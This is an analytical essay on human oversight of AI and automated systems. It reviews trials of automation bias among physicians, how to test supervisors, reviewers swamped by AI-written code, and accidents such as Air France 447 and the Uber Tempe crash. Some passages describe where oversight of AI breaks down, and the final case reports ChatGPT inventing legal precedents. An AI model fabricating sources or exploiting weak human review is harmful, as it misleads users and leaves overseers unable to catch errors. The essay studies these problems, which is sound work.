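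Reviewers who did not know which group each physician was in scored the diagnostic reasoning. Physicians given error-free recommendations averaged 84.9 per cent, and those given recommendations with errors in three of the six cases averaged 73.3 per cent. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). That difference is averaged over all six cases, so if the two groups did equally well on the three where both had correct advice, the loss on the other three was about 28 points. Only about 70 per cent of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, so the effect on those who did was probably larger.

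After 20 hours of training, physicians in the trial still lost 14 points to wrong advice. The trial cannot show how much the course helped, because *Trust or Verify?* (Akhtar, 2025), the registration entry, required every participant to have taken it. Measuring the benefit would require comparing trained and untrained physicians, with some in each group given correct advice and others partly wrong advice. If untrained physicians lost 21 points to wrong advice, the course would have removed a third of the loss. If they lost 14, it would have made no difference. If they lost only 10, it would have made physicians easier to mislead, which is possible because 20 hours of learning to use a chatbot may also increase people's confidence in it.

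In *Exploring the Effects of Machine Learning Literacy Interventions on Laypeople's Reliance on Machine Learning Models* (2022), Chun-Wei Chiang and Ming Yin randomly gave some members of the public a short tutorial before they made decisions with a model's help. A suitable tutorial reduced over-reliance among people who were good at the task themselves, but it made no difference to people who were not. This suggests that a literacy course helps people use knowledge they already have but cannot replace that knowledge. The tutorial was short and online, so a professional course might have different effects.

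Courses for future professionals have had little testing. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a pilot in which second-year medical students heard a lecture on AI's abilities and limits, then worked on a diagnosis with a chatbot. It notes that few researchers have evaluated the risks of using AI at this stage of training. Until someone runs a trial comparing trained and untrained groups, a hospital has no good evidence that an AI literacy course will make its doctors better at catching errors.

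### Can training make human oversight effective?

Organisations often rely on trained supervisors as a safeguard. The argument for doing so has four premises:

1. The supervisor has the information, time and authority she needs to catch errors and correct them.
2. When she misses errors, the main reason is something that training can change, such as ignorance of how the system fails or lack of practice in checking.
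3. The training she receives does change this, and the change lasts at work.
4. She does not cancel out the benefit by rejecting correct outputs.

If all four are true, trained overseers will catch more errors than untrained ones, without doing more harm than good. They may still not catch enough errors to make the system acceptable.

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green surveyed 41 policies and argued from experiments and field studies that people are unable to perform the oversight these policies expect. He thinks the policies do harm by making flawed algorithms look acceptable and shifting responsibility onto front-line staff. He wants agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, provide evidence that people can oversee it as proposed, and submit both for public review before adopting it.

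Most experiments on over-reliance tested people who had never practised with failures, so they show only how badly unprepared people oversee a system. Bahner's results show that preparation can improve oversight, but the improvement came from a few students on the day of their training and was confined to one kind of failure. Qazi's physicians had much longer training, and wrong advice still misled them.

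Another reply is that even imperfect oversight can be worth improving. If training cut the share of wrong outputs that the supervisor accepts from 60 to 40 per cent in the starting example, and changed nothing else, the team's accuracy would rise from 89.5 to 91.5 per cent. That may well justify the cost of a course. But Green's point about legitimacy would still apply. An agency that told benefit claimants a trained person checks every decision would still be letting through 40 per cent of the algorithm's errors.

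Airport screening is the best practical evidence against the view that people cannot do this kind of work. Screeners catch most smuggled test items even though real threats are extremely rare. But airports give them planted threats, immediate feedback, short spells at the X-ray machine and compulsory retraining. A bomb is also visible in the image at the time of the check. A judge reviewing an algorithm's prediction that a defendant will reoffend has no such evidence, because the event has not happened yet. Training can help people recognise an error only if the information available to them could reveal it.

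Green's criticism of policies that require a competent person without checking whether anyone could do the job is persuasive, but his evidence doesn't show that oversight fails everywhere. His demand for evidence in advance is reasonable even if one disagrees with his conclusion. An organisation could meet part of that demand by testing its supervisors on the actual system.

### Interface, workload and time

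Changing how a system presents its advice can help people who have already had training. Qazi, Ali and colleagues tested this with 72 physicians in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026). According to the trial's registry entry, participants needed at least ten hours' training in using language models. As in the earlier trial, the physicians worked through six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT, three of which were deliberately wrong. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark test, plus an accuracy rating and a traffic-light colour for each recommendation, which the researchers derived from the ratings of three other language models. These physicians scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others.

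The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 1.4 to 13.9 points, so the benefit could be slight or substantial. The trial tested the general accuracy figure and the traffic light together, so it cannot show which of them helped. It also does not show that interface changes work better than training, because everyone had training. The traffic light is itself automated advice and can be wrong, and physicians may check a wrong recommendation less carefully when it has a green light. This could happen on the hardest cases if the models giving the ratings tend to make the same mistakes as ChatGPT.

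Workload limits what trained people can do. CASRA's *Science Security* (2018), the newsletter of a Swiss centre for aviation security research, describes a study of airport screeners whose hit rate began to fall after ten minutes when their workload was high, and fell faster as the shift went on. The drop at ten minutes was only 2 per cent. These screeners were qualified professionals doing their normal job, so rotating them more often addresses the cause better than a longer course would. At the airport that Buser and colleagues studied, screeners usually changed position about every 20 minutes.

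An example with invented figures shows how time and skill interact. A supervisor has 50 minutes to check 100 outputs, and a proper check takes two minutes, so she can check only 25. She recognises 40 per cent of the errors in those.

| | Share of errors in the outputs she checks | Share of those she recognises | Share of all errors she catches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 25% | 40% | 10% |
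| Training doubles her skill | 25% | 80% | 20% |
| A signal guides her to the riskier outputs | 50% | 40% | 20% |
| She has time to check everything | 100% | 40% | 40% |
| Training and enough time | 100% | 80% | 80% |

Here, doubling her skill helps no more than a signal that directs her to the outputs most likely to be wrong, and half as much as giving her enough time. Training adds 10 percentage points if she is rushed and 40 if she is not, so an employer who pays for a course and then sets an impossible quota wastes most of the money. The signal may be the cheapest improvement, but she will miss errors that it doesn't flag.

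### What a competence test should measure

A test of someone who supervises an AI system should measure how well she does the task unaided, how many planted errors she detects, and how often she rejects correct advice.

People's performance with an AI system should be compared with their unaided performance. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026), by Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 13 Spanish family doctors carried out 260 consultations with simulated patients. An AI system suggested diagnoses in every consultation, but the doctors saw them in only some. When the system's main suggestion was wrong, the doctors' first diagnosis matched it in 55.8 per cent of cases if they could see it, and in 38.8 per cent if they could not. An examiner who counted every match as automation bias would have greatly exaggerated the problem,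 because the doctors often made the same mistake on their own. The 17-point difference is a better estimate of the effect of seeing the suggestion, though the study was too small to rule out chance.

An examiner can divide a set of cases with known answers into two halves of similar difficulty. One candidate does the first half unaided and the second half with the AI system, and another does the reverse. A candidate who makes many errors unaided needs to learn the task. A candidate who does well unaided but accepts the system's errors needs practice at checking its output.

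Planted errors should cover each kind of error the system is known to make, including omissions, because skill at catching one kind may not carry over to another. They should also look like the system's real errors, or candidates will learn to spot the fakes. A short test gives only a rough result. If a candidate catches 16 of 20 planted errors, her true rate could plausibly be from 58 to 92 per cent. If she catches 80 of 100, the range narrows to about 71 to 87 per cent. A hospital should therefore not remove someone from duty because she caught 15 errors when the pass mark was 16.

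The test also needs enough correct outputs to measure how often the candidate rejects them. Suppose one radiologist catches 90 per cent of planted errors but also rejects 20 per cent of correct outputs, and another catches 70 per cent and rejects 2 per cent. With a tool that is right in 950 of 1,000 scans, the first radiologist would catch 45 of the 50 errors and wrongly reject 190 correct outputs. The second would catch 35 errors and wrongly reject 19. The first would score higher on a test of planted errors alone, but she is the better supervisor only if missing an error is more than about 17 times as harmful as rejecting a correct output.

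## Whether a supervisor must be able to do the task

Testing how well a supervisor does a task unaided makes sense only if her job requires that ability. A common but stricter requirement is that she be at least as skilled as the system she supervises. A good radiologist supervising a mediocre scan-reading tool easily meets this requirement, but nobody can meet it when the system outperforms everyone available to supervise it. Language models have already outscored doctors on written diagnostic cases.

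### The argument for equal skill

The requirement rests on three premises:

1. A supervisor has to recognise when an output is wrong.
2. To recognise a wrong output, she has to be able to produce the right one.
3. Someone less accurate than the system will be wrong too often to correct it.

The first premise is true of anyone who checks individual outputs, but the second is true of only some tasks. For example, someone who wears an automated insulin pump could not match its dosing calculations, but a fingerstick test can show her that the glucose sensor is wrong.

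The third premise confuses average accuracy with accuracy in a particular case. Suppose an AI system is right in 90 cases out of 100, its supervisor would be right in 80 working alone, and their mistakes are unrelated. Both are right in 72 cases, only the AI in 18, only the supervisor in 8, and neither in 2. If q is the share of the 26 cases with one right answer between them that she settles correctly, the team's accuracy is

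A = 0.72 + 0.26q

The supervisor's final accuracy is 0.90 if she always defers to the AI and 0.80 if she always insists on her own answer. She improves on the AI if q, the probability that she picks the right answer when only one of them is right, is above 18/26, or about 69 per cent. Her accuracy could in principle reach 0.98. A less accurate person can therefore be a useful supervisor if she can tell whose answer is better. She adds less if she and the AI tend to fail on the same difficult cases.

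### Doing, checking and stopping

Doing a task, recognising a wrong result, and knowing when to stop and call someone else are separate abilities. For example, most people would need a while to find two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,051, but anyone who can multiply can confirm that 83 × 97 is correct.

Formal proofs are an extreme example of this difference. A program can check every step of a formal proof against fixed rules of logic. A supervisor who could never have found the proof can rely on that program, but she must still check that the AI system proved the right statement. If she needed a result about all whole numbers and the system proved it only for even ones, the program would still accept the proof.

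A test suite, which runs a program on chosen inputs and compares the results with the expected ones, gives a weaker guarantee. AI-written payroll code could pass every test and still miscalculate holiday pay for part-time staff if nobody wrote a test for that case. The supervisor need not be able to write the code, but she must know enough about payroll to notice which tests are missing.

Checking a diagnosis takes much of the same skill as making one. To judge whether "pneumonia" is right, a doctor has to consider what else could explain the patient's symptoms, which is a large part of diagnosing. The system's overall accuracy doesn't show whether a particular diagnosis is right. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* (Toma and Yusupov, 2026) gives the example of a classifier that detects 95 per cent of pneumonia cases and correctly clears 90 per cent of other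 patients. If 100 patients in 1,000 have pneumonia, it will raise 95 correct alarms and 90 false ones, so the doctor still has to work out whether each alarm is correct.

An office worker can look up whether a case cited in an AI system's legal argument exists. Deciding whether the case supports the argument requires reading it with some legal training. To find out whether the system left out a more important case, a lawyer has to repeat much of the research. Someone who has confirmed only that the cited cases exist may still feel she has checked the argument.

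People also tend to defer to AI more readily as its output becomes harder to corroborate, according to the review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*. The same review reports that explanations of the output do not consistently reduce automation bias and can increase trust in wrong advice.

Knowing when to stop relying on an AI system can require much less expertise than doing the task. Toma and Yusupov note that classifiers trained on patients of mixed ages can fail completely on X-rays of children's wrists, because growing bones look different. A technician who cannot diagnose a fracture can see that the patient is eight years old and send the image to a specialist. This works only when the case is visibly unusual and a specialist is available. The technician has no reason to stop when the system gives a wrong answer about an ordinary-looking adult.

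Being able to do a task does not guarantee good checking either. Very experienced radiologists in the BI-RADS experiment could read mammograms well but still followed many wrong suggestions.

### When the system scores higher than its supervisors

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports a late 2023 experiment in which 50 American physicians had an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients. All could use their normal reference sources, and a randomly chosen half could also use GPT-4. Scorers, who did not know which physicians could use GPT-4, gave points for plausible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, the final diagnosis and the next steps.

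The physicians' median score was 76 per cent with GPT-4 and 74 per cent without it, a difference that could be due to chance (95 per cent confidence interval −4 to 8 points). GPT-4 alone scored 92 per cent. The result is now dated, as it concerns an old model and users with little practice. Of the 50 physicians, 29 had never used such a chatbot or used one less than once a month.

The trial did not test why the physicians gained so little. Goh and colleagues suggest that the physicians' questions to the chatbot may have been worse than the carefully developed prompt that the researchers used for GPT-4 alone. Physicians may also have dismissed correct suggestions. Or the scoring may have favoured the model, because it rewarded complete written reasoning and a hurried physician may leave out things she knows. If poor questions were the problem, the remedy would be lessons in prompting. If physicians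 dismissed good advice, it would be practice in weighing advice. If the scoring favoured the model, part of the gap may not matter for patients.

Sánchez calls this the only randomised trial of open-ended diagnostic reasoning, but others have followed. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) largely removed the prompting problem by having 70 physicians paste whole cases into a customised version of GPT-4. The system gave its own assessment and could point out where it differed from the physician's. Physicians who answered before seeing the AI's opinion averaged 75 per cent at first and 82 per cent after revising their answers. Those who saw the AI's opinion first averaged 85 per cent.

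This supports the view that the way physicians used GPT-4 held them back in the earlier trial. However, the 75 per cent baseline came from people who were about to get a second attempt, and they may not have tried their hardest on the first. Everett and colleagues also saw signs that the AI's supposedly independent opinion followed the physician's answer once it had been given one. A supervisor who wants an independent second opinion should therefore keep her answer out of the prompt.

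In *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2026) asked 97 participants, three-quarters of them kidney specialists, to diagnose complex kidney cases. Some saw fixed suggestions from GPT-5 but did not prompt the model themselves.

| | Measure | Without AI | With AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues | Median score for reasoning | 74% | 76% | 92% |
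| Everett and colleagues | Average score for reasoning | 75% | 82% and 85% | 87% in the results, 90% in the abstract |
| Bentegeac and colleagues | Right diagnosis among the top three | 37.2% | 57.5% | 77.1% |

Participants whose first answer was wrong switched to a right answer in only 85 of the 178 cases in which GPT-5's suggestion was right. Failure to accept correct advice therefore explains much of the remaining gap in this trial. Only 1 of 69 initially right answers became wrong after a wrong suggestion. This is weak evidence that participants could resist bad advice, because the 69 appear to include cases in which GPT-5 was also right.

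People with less skill can gain even more from AI. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a trial with 68 students, those with a language model put the right diagnosis first in 77.5 per cent of cases, compared with 32.4 per cent for the others. Of the students with the model, 85.3 per cent recognised a rare disease of the blood vessels that none of the others did. The students with the model accepted a correct answer that they could not have produced, but their scores are no evidence that they would have rejected a wrong one.

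Benefits for patients are harder to find. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* reports a trial in Kenya with 103 clinical officers and 9,691 patients. Treatment failed for 2.2 per cent of patients whose clinicians had a language model and 2.0 per cent of the others. After adjustment, the odds of failure with the model were 0.77 times the odds without it (confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08), a result consistent with either a useful benefit or a slight harm.

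Goh and colleagues warn that an AI system's high scores when working alone do not show that it could replace the doctor, because clinicians had already selected and summarised the facts in each case. Somebody still has to question and examine the patient, and an error at that stage would lead to errors in the model's output too.

### When output outgrows the time to check it

Software companies face a different problem, because AI agents can produce code faster than people can read it. Before merging a change into a shared program, developers submit it for review. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a company whose technology chief had told staff to double their output with AI. Average output per active developer rose 2.09 times, from 21.2 changes a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The paper's main estimate of AI's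 own contribution is smaller, about 1.5 times, and is based on developers who chose when to adopt it.

The number of changes grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew 1.5-fold. The share of changes that any human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share that received a written human comment fell from 39 to 21 per cent. The share that received automated review rose from about 19 to 84 per cent.

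For every 100 changes at the start, there were 310 at the end. Reviewers therefore commented on more changes, about 65 instead of 39, but the number that no human reviewed rose from about 11 to 99.

Developers did not reverse a larger share of changes afterwards, which is some evidence against a sudden drop in quality. He and colleagues caution that this measure misses many defects and problems that emerge slowly. AI-written changes seem to have needed more human attention than others. They took about 20 per cent longer to go from first human review to merging, after allowing for their size, author and month.

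A reviewer who could have written every change herself can still run out of time. Suppose a team has 40 reviewer hours a week for 80 changes, or 30 minutes each. At 2.09 times the volume, there are about 167 changes, and each gets about 14 minutes. If a proper review still takes 30 minutes, the team can review fewer than half of them, and reviewing them all would take about 84 hours. The changes may also be longer, as they were at this company, where the median length rose from 35 to 61 lines.

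Other projects show that limited review is common but not inevitable. *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that 79 per cent of merged changes that people made with AI in open-source projects had no outside review or comment. Contributors who owned little of the code got faster approval and less scrutiny than core members. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that, across 224 organisations, human review was typically 8.1 percentage points less common for AI-assisted changes than for others. The gap disappeared after weighting by contributor, so a few prolific people may account for it.

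Apart from the time they take to review, long tasks are difficult to supervise because an agent that misunderstands a request in its first step may do hours of consistent work on the wrong problem. A reviewer who sees only the finished code has to reconstruct what the agent was trying to do. Gaube and colleagues think that real-time oversight may not be feasible when several agents interact.

### What to require when people are outperformed

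One position is to require supervisors to master the task anyway. Someone who has mastered it can compare the system's answer with one they reached independently, notice errors that nobody anticipated, and take over if the system stops. For example, the breast-imaging residents who had finished their rotation were barely influenced by wrong estimates.

But people who have mastered a task may still check it poorly, and mastery may be unattainable. GPT-5 outscored a group made up mostly of kidney specialists, so a rule requiring supervisors to match the AI's skill would have disqualified most of the group from supervising it on those cases. People who can do the task well may also become scarce if learners never acquire the skill. If a proof-checking program can verify the work, the rule would exclude capable supervisors for no benefit.

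Others would require skill in verification instead. This skill matches the supervisor's job, and an employer can test it with planted errors. The requirement also allows for a supervisor who is right less often than the AI but can tell which of them is right when they disagree. But verification sometimes depends on task knowledge. A doctor needs much of the same knowledge to check a diagnosis as to make one. A test with planted errors also covers only the kinds of error the examiners thought of.

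If competence is divided across a team, no one person has to know everything. The technician stops the scan of the child's wrist, a specialist reads it, and an analyst watches for patterns of error across the hospital. Gaube and colleagues favour this approach, and it is realistic because few people are expert in both medicine and AI failures. Its weakness is the handover, where each person may assume that another has checked. If everyone refers difficult cases to the same specialist, she soon has the same problem as the software reviewers. Dividing the work also doesn't help when nobody on the team has a necessary skill.

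The most restrictive position is to limit deployment to what people can check, which keeps the promise of human oversight. In the software example, the team would accept only 80 changes a week until it had more reviewers or better automatic tests. This position is attractive where an undetected error could do serious harm, because the other three all depend on somebody being able to find the error.

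If supervisors must be able to verify a system's answers, people may have to do without a better system. If GPT-5's lead on the kidney cases carried over to real patients, refusing to use it because doctors could not verify each answer would leave some patients with worse diagnoses. An organisation can also check a system's overall accuracy without having a person check every output, as researchers did in the trial of the diabetic retinopathy system.

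That reply works only if someone can eventually establish the right answers and the system's conditions stay similar. Toma and Yusupov cite a review in which most radiology systems did at least somewhat worse on outside data. A hospital that stops checking each case therefore has to measure accuracy on its own patients, and measure it again when its equipment or patients change. The people who do this need skill in sampling and statistics, and access to experts who can establish the right answers.

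## When a failure can be put down to poor training

After an accident that a supervisor or operator failed to prevent, somebody usually proposes more training. The proposal assumes that poor training caused the failure, which is true only if three things hold:

1. The person lacked an identifiable competence.
2. Feasible training would have supplied it.
3. With that competence, the outcome would probably have been different.

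Suppose a radiologist misses a bleed. If she skipped the scan to save time, the cause was not a lack of competence. If the bleed did not show on the image, no course would have helped her find it. If nobody told her that the scan tool performs poorly on scans taken after surgery, a short lesson could have filled that gap, but with ten seconds for each scan she might have missed the bleed anyway.

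The word "probably" can be made exact. Let p₀ be the share of untrained people who would fail in the situation, and p₁ the share of trained people who would. If training never makes anyone fail, the share of untrained people's failures that it would have prevented is

(p₀ − p₁) / p₀

The share of failures due to missing training is above one half only if training cuts the failure rate by more than half. In the spacecraft experiment by Bahner and colleagues, 80 per cent of students without practice in missed faults overlooked the first one, against 18 per cent of those with it. The share is therefore 62/80, or about 78 per cent, so a student who overlooked that fault without such practice could fairly blame her training. The practice made no difference to whether students later followed the wrong diagnosis, so she could not blame her training for that error.

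Accident investigators have only one crew to study, so they must estimate these two percentages from simulations and from what other crews did in similar trouble. The threshold is also a poor guide to spending. Training that prevents a quarter of failures may be well worth its cost, even though nobody could say that the lack of it probably caused any particular accident.

### What "operator error" can hide

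The same visible mistake can come from poor training, poor design, understaffing, fatigue or lack of authority. Each cause has a different remedy, so an investigator needs to ask questions that distinguish between them.

| Possible cause | Question for the investigator |
|---|---|
| Poor training | Would she still fail when rested, with enough time, a clear display and the power to act? |
| Poor design | Do well-trained colleagues make the same mistake with this equipment? |
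| Understaffing | Could anyone do all this work in the time available? |
| Fatigue | Does she do the task well after a night's sleep? |
| Lack of authority | Did she see the problem but have no permitted way to act on it? |

A failure can have more than one cause. A confusing display may cause errors only among people who have never practised with it, in which case either a better display or better training would have prevented the failure.

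Calling a failure "operator error" ends the inquiry before anyone asks these questions. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) names the result after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a "moral crumple zone", a person with limited control over an automated system absorbs the blame for its failure, which protects the reputation of the technology.

Elish's first example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away, but the operators thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. No control room instrument showed the water level directly, so the operators relied on a reading that the open valve had made misleading. Less than two weeks later, a front-page headline in the Los Angeles Times blamed the accident primarily on human error. But managers had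 ignored recurring trouble with the filter where the accident began, and had told workers to cut corners when testing valves.

The presidential commission on the accident also found that the operators' training was greatly deficient for handling serious accidents. Blaming the operators was therefore unfair, but poor training did partly explain the failure. The operators had no direct reading of the water level, and nobody had prepared them to work without one.

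In aviation, certification rules can shift blame onto the pilot. According to Elish, an autopilot meets its standard as long as the pilot gets a specified time to take control. If the takeover then goes badly, the autopilot still counts as having worked correctly, which leaves only the pilot to blame.

Not every accident produces a moral crumple zone. Between 1985 and 1987, a radiotherapy machine called the Therac-25 gave six patients massive overdoses. The technician's screen indicated that the machine had delivered no dose, so the technician gave another. The public heard of the accidents nearly two years after the first. By then, inquiries had traced the fault to the software, and the press blamed the computer. Elish infers that people blame operators most readily in the first days after a well-publicised accident, when few facts are known.

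Elish studied public perceptions of accidents, mostly through American news coverage, and did not set out to establish what caused them. Elish's concept of the moral crumple zone is a good reason to distrust early blame, but it cannot show that the person closest to the accident did their job properly. Blaming poor training can also protect a technology, because it lets the manufacturer leave the equipment as it is.

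### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009 an Air France Airbus A330 was cruising at 35,000 feet from Rio de Janeiro to Paris with 228 people on board. Two copilots were at the controls while the captain rested. According to the *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) by BEA, the French air accident investigation authority, ice crystals probably blocked the Pitot probes, the tubes that measure airspeed, and the autopilot disconnected. Within ten seconds, the copilot flying the aircraft pulled the nose up to 11 degrees. Less than a minute after the autopilot disconnected, the aircraft had climbed to about 38,000 feet, lost speed and stalled, meaning that its wings no longer produced enough lift.

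The way out of a stall is to lower the nose. The copilot who was flying mostly kept it up, although a stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds. Neither copilot mentioned the warning, and the captain, who came back after about a minute and a half, did not recognise the stall either. The airspeed on the left-hand display was wrong for only 29 seconds, but the aircraft hit the sea 4 minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot disconnected, and everyone on board died.

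The training records of all three pilots were complete. They held the licences and ratings they needed, and each had practised the procedure for unreliable airspeed in a simulator during the 2008–09 training season. The copilot who was flying had done so only four months before the accident.

The copilots' training differed from the emergency they faced. They had never trained at high altitude in either this procedure or flying by hand. They had practised approaching a stall at about 10,000 feet, expecting the warning and with their response prepared. At cruising altitude the margin before a stall is much smaller. The simulator exercise could present the airspeed failure as a simple disagreement between instruments, whereas the real one came with a burst of alarms and messages. Casner and colleagues later surprised pilots with emergencies the pilots had practised, and they had trouble for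 much the same reason.

The BEA investigators asked whether another crew would have responded in the same way. They had data on thirteen earlier flights on which A330s or the similar A340s lost reliable airspeed in cruise. None of those crews appeared to have applied the procedure, and four did not identify the problem. Nine of the flights had stall warnings, and many crews in such events thought the warning was inconsistent with the situation. Yet none of the thirteen aircraft stalled, and apart from some deliberate descents, all stayed within about a thousand feet of their altitude.

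Crews on those flights often failed to recall the procedure, and this did no harm by itself, so it cannot explain the crash. Flight 447 differed in that the copilot made strong, sustained nose-up inputs. A simulation supports this explanation, since without any inputs from the copilot the aircraft would have rolled gradually to the left but changed little in pitch and altitude. The missing competences were therefore gentle handling at high altitude and recognition of a stall. However, thirteen flights are a small sample, and crews who get through such an event may have faced a milder version of it.

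Training pilots in those competences was at least partly feasible. The investigators recommended regular practice in manual handling and stall recovery at high altitude, so they presumably thought it practical. But they also thought it difficult or even impossible for a simulator to reproduce all the ways an airspeed failure can look, and pilots who know the scenario in advance are not startled.

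Poor design is a strong rival explanation. The aircraft's computers had detected that the measured speeds disagreed, but they displayed no message about it to the crew. The flight director, a pair of bars on the display that guide the pilot's inputs, vanished and reappeared several times and sometimes directed the pilot to raise the nose. The stall warning stopped when the measured speed fell below 60 knots. It could then start again when the pilot lowered the nose, which made lowering the nose seem like a mistake when it was the correct action. Airbus and Air France had already decided to replace this model of probe, and Air France had modified its first aircraft on 30 May, two days before the accident.

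The evidence for fatigue is weaker. The voice recording contained no objective sign of it, although the investigators could not find out how much the crew had slept in Rio.

On this evidence, poor training counts as one of several causes. A crew used to flying by hand at that altitude would probably have kept the aircraft level, as less prepared crews had done. A clear message about the speeds might also have saved the flight.

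French courts have disagreed about the third part of the test. In 2023 a lower court acquitted Air France and Airbus of involuntary manslaughter. According to Claims Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash* (2026), the court found that the companies had made some errors of "imprudence" but saw "no indisputable link of causality" with the accident. On 21 May 2026 the Cour d'appel de Paris (2026), the city's court of appeal, convicted both companies and fined each €225,000, the maximum. It treated missing and unsuitable training as negligence by Air France that had contributed indirectly but certainly to the deaths, and rejected the argument that the pilots' errors alone had caused the crash.

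The presiding judge said the lower court had overlooked the causal chain within which the pilots acted, according to AFP's *Air France, Airbus convicted of manslaughter in 2009 Paris-Rio crash* (2026). In *Crash du vol AF447*, the pilots' union SNPL welcomed the judgment, as a pilots' union could be expected to, because it did not reduce the accident to isolated human error. Airbus objected in *AF447 Flight* (2026) that the judgment contradicts the acquittal and the investigating judges' 2019 decision to dismiss the case. Air France and Airbus both said they would appeal to France's highest court.

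A criminal court needs more certainty about the cause of a failure than an employer deciding what to fix. Someone can agree with the 2023 judges that nobody had proved the causal link beyond dispute and still believe that better training would probably have saved the flight. Insurance Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty of Manslaughter Over 2009 Atlantic Crash* (2026) contrasts the safety investigators' focus on the pilots with the wider chain of causes in the judgment. The contrast is real but easy to overstate, because the investigators also listed training, displays and the failure to learn from earlier incidents as contributing factors.

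### The Patriot shootings of 2003

The Patriot is an American air defence system that can engage missiles and aircraft largely automatically. During the invasion of Iraq in March and April 2003, according to Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths*, Patriot batteries apparently shot down nine Iraqi missiles, but also one British and one American fighter, killing three aircrew. Another Patriot unit mistakenly tracked a second American fighter, whose pilot responded by attacking the unit's radar.

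In 2004, the British Ministry of Defence published the findings of its inquiry into the first shooting. A Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait. The Patriot's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radar, so the crew believed their battery was under attack. They received no signal identifying the aircraft as friendly. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired. If they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its course changed.

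The inquiry described the crew as fully trained, but their training had concentrated on generic threats rather than threats specific to Iraq or spotting false alarms. An Army briefing reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) made a similar criticism of the whole force. For twelve years, the officers who direct Patriot fire had trained mainly against ballistic missiles, and although their qualifications were in order, some of the skills they needed to keep track of all aircraft had faded.

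The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US Secretary of Defense, placed more of the blame on the system. According to SpaceNews, the panel found that the Patriot had too much autonomy and that troops should have had a larger role in choosing targets. The equipment for telling friend from enemy performed poorly, and commanders could not combine the Patriot's radar data with data from other sensors. Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq* quotes the panel as saying that the problem behind the shootings was "not exactly a surprise".

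The panel's explanation overlaps with the Army's. The panel noted that the Army had trained operators to trust the system's software, which made sense against a mass missile attack, when nobody would have time to examine each target. These crews had learned what the Army taught them, but that training did not suit skies full of friendly aircraft. Giving troops a larger role in choosing targets would not have helped unless they could also recognise a false target.

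The case seems to meet the first two parts of the test. The crews lacked practice in recognising false alarms, and the army, which already trained them for other targets, could have added this. The third part is plausible for the Tornado, because a short delay would probably have saved it. But a well-trained crew would still have had about a minute to decide, with a wrong classification, no identifying signal and rules that allowed them to fire in self-defence. The battery also lacked communications equipment that would have given it a fuller picture of the airspace. A working identification signal would probably have prevented the shooting without any change in training.

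### The Uber test car in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car running Uber's automated driving software killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car had a safety driver, whose job was to watch the system and take over in an emergency. The driver was looking down for much of the last few seconds and looked up about a second before the car hit Herzberg. The US National Transportation Safety Board's final report, published in 2019, found that the software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but kept reclassifying her and never identified her as a pedestrian.

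Uber had trained the driver for the job and prohibited her from using a phone while driving. The Board concluded that her phone had distracted her throughout the trip, and that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. She needed to be able to watch the road, recognise a person crossing it and brake, and nothing suggests that she couldn't. The case therefore fails the first part of the test.

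The driver was not necessarily the only one at fault. The Board named her distraction as the probable cause, but it also criticised Uber for assessing risk poorly, supervising its drivers ineffectively and lacking measures against automation complacency. About five months earlier, the company had cut the crew of each car from two people to one. A camera recorded the drivers, but managers rarely checked the footage. They had given one person a long, monotonous monitoring task, in which attention declines even among motivated people, and had relied on a rule to keep her attentive.

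Design choices also made the driver the last safeguard. As Elish notes, the Volvo's own safety features were disabled while Uber's software was driving, and they would probably have stopped the car in time. Uber had also programmed its software to delay emergency braking by a second, to avoid reacting to false alarms, and the software had no way to warn her during that second.

Within days, Tempe's police chief said that Uber would probably not be at fault and that the driver might face charges. Prosecutors later decided not to charge the company. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Elish saw the case becoming a moral crumple zone before the Board had completed its investigation. The Board's findings partly support this view, because they spread responsibility far more widely than the criminal case did. But Elish's definition fits people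 with limited control, and this driver had a steering wheel, a brake and several seconds to use them.

A course on complacency might have helped the driver a little. A second person in the car, an alert when her eyes left the road, or a manager who watched the recordings would have addressed the problem more directly. Uber could have used its own footage to check whether its drivers were following their training.

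### Lawyers who filed invented cases

In these accidents, companies or armies had assigned people to control or watch a system. A lawyer who uses a chatbot for research is a relying user, but she is also responsible for what she files. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a New York injury claim against an airline, a lawyer with about thirty years' experience asked ChatGPT for precedents, and it supplied decisions that did not exist. A colleague signed the brief without reading the cases. In June 2023 the judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000.

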